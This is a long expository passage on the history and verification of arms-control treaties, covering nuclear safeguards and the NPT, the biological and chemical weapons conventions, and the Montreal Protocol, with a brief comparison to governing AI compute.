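Because the American bomb project was secret, hardly anyone worked on a plan for controlling the bomb until the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks, but Churchill thought him close to committing "mortal crimes". By the time Acheson's committee reported, newspapers had exposed a Soviet spy ring and relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were deteriorating. Scientists who supported international control were also spending much of their time on the debate in Congress over who should control nuclear energy at home.

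Secrecy also distorted the decision. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four. Groves could dismiss such critics because he controlled the secret information, including the details of his attempt to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Officials who expected a long monopoly saw little reason to trade it away. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. Even American war planners did not know how few bombs existed. A plan from January 1946 called for 196, at a time when the United States had only a handful.

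The negotiators' sincerity is harder to judge. Zaidi and Dafoe think that Acheson's committee believed in its plan, but that Baruch and his team preferred no deal to one that required real concessions. By mid-1946 the US government was negotiating mainly to make the Soviet Union look responsible for the failure. Soviet diplomats also wanted propaganda and information about the American programme. However, cynical supporters were useful at first, because the plan would never have become official policy without them.

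Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that earlier planning or better information would have saved the talks. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and the two countries were already in conflict over Europe and Iran. An agreement would have needed much bigger changes, such as a Soviet leader willing to accept second place. This is a judgement about a single case, made with limited access to Soviet records. It seems better supported for 1946, when both governments had largely given up, than for 1944, when nobody made an offer.

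### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

After 1946 governments gave up on international ownership and tried instead to limit how many countries had nuclear weapons. The UN created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that countries did not use it for weapons. In 1958 Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

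Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. Any other country that joins must do so without nuclear weapons.

| | What they gave | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon states (United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China) | Promises not to help others get nuclear weapons, to share civilian technology and to negotiate disarmament in good faith | Legal recognition of a status closed to everyone else, and fewer nuclear rivals |
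| All other parties | A promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspections of all their nuclear material | The same promise from their neighbours, access to civilian technology and the prospect of disarmament |

This bargain was possible partly because the superpowers could now destroy each other. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that this mutual vulnerability gave both superpowers an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to prevent a West German bomb. The superpowers also gave up much less than Baruch's plan would have required, since the treaty did not require them to destroy any weapons.

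The Non-Proliferation Treaty holds non-nuclear states to their promises more strictly than nuclear ones. The IAEA can check whether Japan has diverted plutonium, but the treaty sets no deadline for the nuclear states to disarm and provides no inspectors to verify that they do. India refused to join, objecting that the treaty made the nuclear states' privilege permanent, and Pakistan and Israel also refused. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states could no longer use a future vote on keeping it as leverage. Many of them later backed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021 and bans the weapons for all its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

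A party can also leave the NPT with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. Fewer countries might have joined without this exit, but it lets a government acquire civilian nuclear technology under the treaty and then withdraw.

### How safeguards work

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, are meant to detect the diversion of enough material for one bomb in time for other governments to react. The agency puts this amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

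1. **Declaration.** A government lists all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that handle it.
2. **Material accounting.** Each plant keeps books, much as a bank does. The material that should be present is the opening stock plus whatever arrived, minus whatever left. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110. If it measures only 108, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for.
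3. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the books with the material by counting, weighing and sampling. Between visits, cameras and tamper-proof seals show whether anyone has moved it.
4. **Referral.** If the agency cannot confirm that all the material is in peaceful use, its director reports to a board of 35 governments. The board can demand corrections and refer the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

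Inspectors can detect a theft with high probability by checking a random sample of containers. Suppose a store holds 300 containers with 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 in each, so that a thief needs to empty at least ten to get 25 kilograms. If inspectors open 62 containers at random, about a fifth of the store, the probability that they miss all ten is roughly (1 − 62/300)¹⁰, or about 10%, which leaves about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container.

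Accounting works less well in very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. So the agency has to rely more on cameras, seals and frequent visits at these plants.

Referral is the weakest step because each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can still veto any punishment, as Gromyko wanted in 1946. A country allied with one of them may therefore escape sanctions even when the inspectors have done their job well.

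### What Iraq hid

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared material without finding a violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as inefficient. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear site that IAEA inspectors visited routinely, but in buildings they had no reason to enter.

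The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete, so they could account for every kilogram Iraq had listed and still miss the uranium it had left out. The agency had a legal right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it had rarely done so and had no information about where to look.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A country that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its factories for sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles of enriched uranium, which may remain years after the equipment is gone.

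The protocol is in force in more than 140 countries, but it is voluntary, so the countries that worry inspectors most can refuse it. It also does not allow inspectors to search anywhere at any time. Still, it makes a secret programme much harder to run, because a government has to hide the mining, factories and research as well as the bomb material. Negotiators took six years after the discovery in Iraq to agree on the text, and many countries took several more to adopt it.

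### North Korea and Iran

North Korea shows that detecting a violation is not enough to stop a country from building a bomb. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its material until 1992. It then declared separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. Chemical analysis by the IAEA indicated several batches, so North Korea had probably separated more than it admitted. When the agency asked for a special inspection, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It may now have about 50 bombs. Inspectors had found the discrepancy more than a decade before the test, but the governments they warned could not agree on a response that worked.

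In 2002 an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in Iran, which spent much of the next decade under sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and unusually close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this material, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States then bombed three nuclear sites, and inspectors lost track of the uranium. A second US and Israeli attack began on 28 February 2026.

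Supporters of the attacks can argue that inspections had failed to stop Iran from getting within weeks of producing weapons-grade uranium. Critics can point out that inspectors knew how much nuclear material Iran had before the bombing but not afterwards. The attacks also give some support to the Soviet fear of 1946 that opening facilities to inspectors helps an enemy choose targets. Other governments may notice that nobody has bombed North Korea since it got nuclear weapons. But North Korea could already bombard Seoul with ordinary artillery, so its nuclear weapons are not the only explanation.

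### How much did the treaty achieve?

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them, counting the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy's figure is a generous standard for judging the treaty, because forecasts at the time often counted the countries that could build a bomb and paid less attention to how many wanted one.

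Nuclear weapons spread more slowly after the treaty took effect, from about one new country every four years to one every fourteen. Six countries built them in the 25 years before, counting Israel, which most historians think did so in that period. Only four did so in the next 56 years: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

Many other countries stopped before they had a weapon. By common counts, about thirty have at least explored building one, including Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil, Argentina, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia.

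The treaty cannot take credit for all of this. At least three other causes were at work:

- **Alliances.** West Germany, Japan and many other countries could rely on American protection and had less need for a bomb.
- **Superpower pressure.** In the 1970s and 1980s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan abandon weapons work by threatening to withdraw support. Taiwan was already bound by the treaty, so its promise alone had not been enough.
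- **Cost.** The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion at the time, or $48 billion in 2011 money by one conversion that Zaidi and Dafoe give. Later programmes could be cheaper, but a small country still had to give up a good deal of conventional military strength to pay for one.

Countries that did not want nuclear weapons were the most willing to promise not to build them, so a simple comparison of NPT members and non-members exaggerates the treaty's effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and found that joining the treaty still made a country less likely to seek a bomb. Their result depends on how well their data capture what governments wanted before joining, which is difficult to measure.

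The treaty probably limited the spread of nuclear weapons mostly in combination with the other causes. American pressure is more effective when a country has already promised not to cheat and inspectors can show that it is cheating. An ally can give up its own bomb more comfortably if its neighbours are under inspection. Without alliances and pressure, though, the treaty would probably have been much weaker. The countries that most wanted a bomb generally stayed out of the treaty, cheated or left.

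### Inspecting the superpowers

The NPT left the superpowers to limit their own arsenals. Their first agreements, in 1972, capped missile launchers and missile defences. Each country used satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. They could count missile silos this way but could not see inside factories, and for decades the Soviet Union rejected most inspections on its territory as spying.

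Mikhail Gorbachev dropped that objection. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and President Reagan signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

The two sides began by exchanging lists of their missiles and bases, and inspectors visited the bases to check the lists. They then watched the other side destroy its missiles and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. After that, each side could make a fixed number of short-notice visits every year. Inspectors flew to an agreed airport and named the site they wanted to see, and their hosts had nine hours to get them there.

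Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk in Russia, still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one, so the treaty let American inspectors X-ray some of the containers leaving the factory.

Both countries gave up existing weapons and opened similar sites at the same time, so neither had to expose itself first. Disagreement over who would go first had defeated Baruch's and Gromyko's proposals. The Soviet Union did, however, destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. A complete ban also made checking easier, because any banned missile found after the deadline was a violation and inspectors did not have to count how many remained. The treaty did not cover the warheads, which each country could remove and keep.

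Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied this, and the United States no longer had the right to inspect the sites. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The world has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Treaties helped reduce the number, as did the end of the Cold War, which removed much of the reason for having so many.

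The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was New START, which took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads (with each bomber counting as one) and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits the two countries' arsenals, which hold nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear weapons. The United States also wants limits on China, which has roughly 600 warheads and is building more. China replies that the countries with several thousand should make cuts first.

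The NPT is still in force, but its members have trouble agreeing on anything new. They review it about every five years, and their May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed statement. Each failure had a different cause, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording about its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. In 2026 the United States insisted that the statement criticise Iran's nuclear programme. Iran refused, and also objected to the removal of a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

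Consensus gives each of the 191 parties something close to a veto, so these failures partly reflect how the conference makes decisions. But the draft had also become much weaker before the talks broke down. According to the United Nations summary, the conference's president removed references to a successor to New START, to promises not to use nuclear weapons first and to North Korea. He also dropped a passage on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) concludes that governments still strongly support the treaty in words but have done little to carry it out. Their existing obligations, including the promise to negotiate disarmament, remain binding. The next review conference is due in 2031.

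## Biological and chemical weapons: a ban without inspections and a ban with them

Governments usually negotiated over biological and chemical weapons together until about 1970, then dealt with each in a separate treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological weapons but gives nobody the job of checking compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Soviet Union violated the BWC on an enormous scale, and Syria violated the CWC. Because the treaties have similar aims and nearly the same members, comparing them helps show what inspections add.

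| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| What members declare | Voluntary annual reports | Weapons, weapons plants and many civilian chemical plants |
| Who investigates a suspected breach | The UN Security Council, if it agrees to | OPCW inspectors |
| Permanent staff | About four | About 500 |

### Why states accepted a ban without inspections

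The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological and chemical weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. In 1968 Britain suggested that a new treaty cover biological weapons first. Britain had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1956 because it saw no military use for them alongside nuclear weapons, according to Asia Times' *Nobody is checking on bioweapons violations* (2021). In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, without waiting for a treaty.

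Britain and the United States lost little by giving up these weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. Biological weapons might also have become a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons for poorer countries, so the nuclear powers gained from a general ban. Britain and the United States therefore preferred to go without them regardless of what the Soviet Union did. Their position was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust dilemma, and a government in that position does not need inspections before it signs a ban.

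Chemical weapons were harder to give up. Armies had used them on a large scale in the First World War, and many countries kept stocks to deter an attack. The United States argued that these countries would not disarm without reliable assurance that others were doing the same, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. The Soviet Union at first wanted one treaty for both kinds of weapon, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate biological ban. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text that December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls inadequate, and China later called the treaty a "sham".

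British ministers also doubted that inspections could work. Fred Mulley told the Geneva disarmament talks in July 1969 that verification in the usual sense was "simply not possible", in a statement quoted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2023). He said that a country could secretly make enough germs for a military attack in a large garage, and that doctors needed many of the same germs. Another minister told Parliament that inspections would have to be too intrusive for many states to accept, according to Hansard's *Geneva disarmament committee draft treaty*. Britain had already left inspections out of its 1969 draft, although Asia Times writes that Britain and the United States dropped them in 1971 to win Soviet support. The Soviet Union removed a narrower provision for the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged attacks.

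The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. This wording covers agents that nobody has invented yet, but whether an agent is banned depends on what its owner intends to do with it. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, points out that members do not have to declare what they hold or prove that they have destroyed anything. They also have not agreed how much of an agent a country may legitimately need. Any such limit would be hard to enforce. Nuclear inspectors can account for plutonium by quantity because it does not multiply, but bacteria that divide every 30 minutes can grow about a thousandfold in five hours under ideal conditions, so a country could turn a legal gram into a kilogram in that time.

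### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union supported the ban without intending to comply, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). In 1973, the year after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that produced medicines and vaccines while secretly developing weapons. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war had broken out.

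Other governments got a strong clue in April 1979, when people in Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the US government blamed a military laboratory. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson initially found the Soviet explanation plausible, but after the Cold War he led a team to the city to investigate. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), reported that at least 66 people had died. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line.

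The treaty offered no good way to settle the matter at the time. The United States could ask the Soviet Union for an explanation, which it did in 1980, or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Most of what outsiders learned came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. He wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had long assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991. If many of his colleagues shared that assumption, earlier visits might have weakened the case for the Soviet programme. But Alibek had spent years making weapons, and his account makes that work easier to excuse.

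In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he ordered the programme to close. Britain, Russia and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits soon stopped, and foreign inspectors never got into Russia's main military laboratories. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, says only that the programme "supposedly" closed.

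### The failed inspection protocol

After these discoveries, many governments wanted to add inspections to the BWC, and they began negotiating a protocol in 1995. Under the 2001 draft, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and vaccine plants, inspectors would visit a random selection of them, and any member could request an investigation of a suspected breach.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the approach behind it. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats but might expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Both objections can be true, since a visit to a vaccine plant could reveal a valuable strain while a weapons laboratory in another city went unnoticed. Supporters replied that declarations and visits would at least make it harder to hide another programme the size of the Soviet one.

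The United States had secrets of its own. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American officials had been running undisclosed biodefence projects. For one, they had built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment to learn how easily an enemy could do it, which supported Mulley's point about the garage. The project may have been legal, but inspectors would have asked awkward questions.

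The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the collapse to the American rejection, but the negotiators had other serious disagreements. Iran and several other countries wanted an end to export restrictions on biological equipment, and Russia wanted fixed limits on quantities. Governments also disagreed about how to start an investigation. Under a "red light" procedure, an investigation goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it, while under a "green light" procedure it needs a vote in favour. A British parliamentary committee noted in *Brief introduction and report* that the United States feared the red light procedure would encourage frivolous requests.

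A new working group is due to report on seven subjects, including verification, to the next review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group had only five days of negotiation left after its August 2026 session. Delegates had made progress on a way to review new science but were still divided over export controls. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the treaty is unlikely to be strengthened quickly, although they expect that an effective one would eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

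False accusations are also difficult to disprove without inspectors. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, claimed that the United States was breaking the treaty through a network of more than 300 laboratories abroad. He gave no documented evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026). In 2022 Russia had asked the UN Security Council to investigate similar claims about Ukraine. Only China voted with it, and ten of the fifteen members abstained.

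### How chemical inspections work

Talks on a chemical weapons ban made slow progress until 1987, when Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet territory. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s made the problem more urgent.

The CWC requires members to declare all their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. It also covers private companies, because a plant that makes pesticides or ink may be able to make ingredients for weapons. Like the BWC, it defines weapons by their purpose, so it bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as one. It also includes three lists of chemicals, called schedules, so that companies know what to report.

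| Category | Example | Civilian use | Annual production that must be declared | Annual production open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX | Very little outside research | Generally 100 grams | All declared plants |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne for most ingredients | 10 tonnes for most ingredients |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
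| Most other organic chemicals | Thousands of products | Very wide | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A routine inspection of a private plant has four steps:

1. The company reports its production to a national office, which sends a declaration to the OPCW every year.
2. The OPCW chooses a plant and gives notice, normally 48 hours for Schedule 2 and 120 hours for Schedule 3.
3. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples, but the company can cover equipment or switch off screens to protect trade secrets.
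4. The inspectors report to the OPCW and the government, which must clear up any discrepancy.

In a normal year the OPCW inspects about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection. If it chose them at random, a given site would have about a 5% chance of a visit each year and a 39% chance of at least one in ten years, but it visits riskier sites more often. The chance of a visit is enough to make a company careful about its records, but routine inspections cover only sites that governments have declared.

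Challenge inspections are meant to close that gap. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the other government has no right to refuse. Under a "red light" procedure, the inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's council vote against it within 12 hours. The host can still limit what inspectors see in sensitive areas, but it must then make a reasonable effort to address the suspicion in some other way.

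No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government may not want to reveal how it learned about a site, and it may fear a retaliatory request. It may also worry that inspectors would arrive too late and find nothing, which would make the suspected country look innocent. The option of requesting an inspection may still deter some cheating, but it is untested against a government determined to obstruct it.

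### Why the chemical industry helped

Chemical companies would lose little business from a ban, since governments paid for most chemical weapons and civilian products earned far more. The industry also needed to repair its reputation, because German companies had helped Iraq and Libya build weapons plants. Every such scandal brought the threat of tighter export controls, and companies preferred one international set of rules to a different set in each country.

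At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries promised to support a ban on chemical weapons. Companies allowed trial inspections at their own plants and helped to write the rules on confidential information. This let them find out what an inspection would cost and, before the treaty was final, change the parts of it that worried them.

Staying out of the treaty was also expensive. From 2000, member countries could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, estimated that its member companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. Many senators opposed the treaty, but the Senate approved it in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

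Drug and biotechnology companies had less reason to help with biological inspections. Much of a company's value may lie in a particular strain or a method of growing it, and a few cells on a swab could reveal that secret. The main American drug companies' association opposed random visits. The BWC protocol also offered them no comparable trade advantage.

### What the chemical ban achieved

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last weapon in the last declared stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to OPCW (2023). Eight countries had declared stocks, and others helped pay for the destruction. Germany contributed more than €350 million, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*. The original deadline was 2007, but Russia did not finish until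 2017 and the United States until 2023. Old nerve agent is difficult to burn or neutralise safely, and people living near the plants had good reason to object to some of the methods.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, soon after sarin attacks on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and a US threat of air strikes. The attacks killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), although some other estimates are lower. Within a year, Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war, so disarmament can be fast when a government fears military attack.

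Syria had not handed over everything. UN and OPCW investigators found that government forces used sarin and chlorine in later attacks, which Syria and Russia denied. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation that was naming those responsible. No member has a veto at the OPCW, so the following year its members were able to vote to let the organisation name those responsible itself. In 2021, almost eight years after Ghouta, they suspended Syria's voting rights, a largely symbolic penalty (i24NEWS, *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

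Inspectors found the hidden weapons only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspects that there were about 100 more. In May 2026 inspectors announced that they had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in July the OPCW restored Syria's vote, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Outsiders also learned most about the Soviet germ programme after political change inside the country.

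Small quantities are even harder to control. An assassin needs far less poison than an army, and the convention lets each country keep up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical and protective purposes. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, attackers in England used the nerve agent Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Members added Novichok agents to the convention's schedules only in November 2019, 20 months after the attack. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on Russian scientists over the Skripal attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

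Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined the treaty, according to AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023). In 2017 two women in Malaysia used VX to kill the half-brother of North Korea's leader, apparently on behalf of North Korean agents.

### What explains the difference?

Military usefulness explains much of how the treaties began. Britain and the United States could accept a ban on germ weapons without verification because they did not want such weapons, whereas countries with chemical weapons wanted proof that others were disarming. But the Soviet military evidently thought germ weapons were useful. Chemical weapons had also lost some of their value by 1990, because modern armies had protective suits and more accurate conventional weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that year, before the CWC existed, to destroy most of their chemical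 stocks, so the treaty was not responsible for all of the tonnage destroyed.

Germ weapons are easier to hide than chemical weapons. A germ programme can start with a few cells, whereas an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and the factories need tonnes of particular ingredients to make it. Inspectors with wide powers can still sometimes find a germ programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made germ weapons. But a government that has not just lost a war is unlikely to accept inspectors with such powers.

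*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as one model for pausing large AI training runs. The comparison works fairly well for chips, because a large project needs many of them and inspectors could count them. Finished models are more like bacteria, since anyone with one copy can quickly make more.

Overlap with civilian work seems to matter less than whether an inspector can tell civilian from military work, because the biological and chemical industries both make things that could become weapons. In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) treats nuclear, biological and chemical arms control as successes that AI cannot easily repeat, partly because civilian and military AI are inseparable and verification is impossible. But British ministers said much the same about biology in 1969,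 and the Soviet programme makes the BWC a doubtful example of success.

The end of the Cold War probably made the chemical treaty possible, but it was not enough on its own. The biological protocol failed ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed, even though negotiators already had the CWC to copy. That failure better supports the explanations based on how easily weapons can be hidden and on what industry wanted. The United States accepted inspections of its chemical companies in 1997, after the chemical industry had lobbied for them, and rejected inspections of its biotechnology companies in 2001, after that industry had lobbied against them. But by 2001 the country also had a new president and was protecting secret biodefence work, so lobbying may not have decided the outcome.

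A comparison of only two treaties cannot separate five explanations, because most of them favor the chemical weapons ban. Chemical weapons were easier to detect, the chemical industry was more helpful, and the final negotiations came at a better time. Isolating the effect of inspections would require a biological weapons treaty with them or a chemical weapons treaty without them, and neither exists.

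The results are also hard to compare. Inspectors can count the chemical weapons that countries have destroyed, but nobody knows how many secret biological weapons programmes exist. The treaty without inspectors looks better if judged only by use. No member is confirmed to have launched a large biological attack since 1975, while Syria gassed its own people after joining the CWC. This difference is probably because commanders find gas more useful than germs.

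## Ozone-depleting chemicals: a treaty that made companies want to comply

Chemical companies lost little business when governments banned chemical weapons. They had much more to lose from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) they sold for refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foam and the cleaning of electronics. Every country has since joined, and members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. Trade rules, subsidies and the prospect of selling substitutes gave governments and companies reasons to comply.

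### What scientists knew in 1987

CFCs are not flammable or toxic, and they hardly react with anything, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. As the ozone layer thins, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The gases spread around the world, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost of the cuts but gets only part of the benefit.

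The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this process in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by more than a third every spring. But when 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists still disagreed about the cause of this "ozone hole". Some blamed air currents or the sun. Nobody had yet shown a clear loss of ozone over the rest of the world. Aircraft measurements that pointed strongly to chlorine became public two weeks after the signing, and good evidence of losses over the northern hemisphere followed in March 1988.

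The treaty's wording reflects this change. The preamble of the original *Montreal Protocol* mentions "precautionary measures" that some countries had already taken. The amended text, reprinted in the Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), also calls ozone depletion a "scientifically established problem".

Acting before the science was settled made sense because the possible harm far exceeded the cost. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the true benefit were only 1% of that, it would exceed the cost. The agency also estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion if the United States cut its emissions alone. These figures depend on assumptions about people not yet born, but they suggest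 that the United States was never in a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs and needed the treaty mainly to bring in other countries.

### How the treaty works

The protocol began with modest limits and tightened them as substitutes improved.

| Meeting | CFC limits for richer countries | CFC limits for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, then half the 1986 level from 1998 | The same limits ten years later |
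| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out by 2010 |

The limits cover both production and consumption, which is defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country therefore cannot meet its target by closing its factories and importing CFCs instead.

Members can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers through an "adjustment", which needs no new ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone, provided it includes most of the richer members and most of the poorer ones. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. Adjustments let the treaty respond to new evidence much faster than nuclear safeguards did after the discoveries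 in Iraq.

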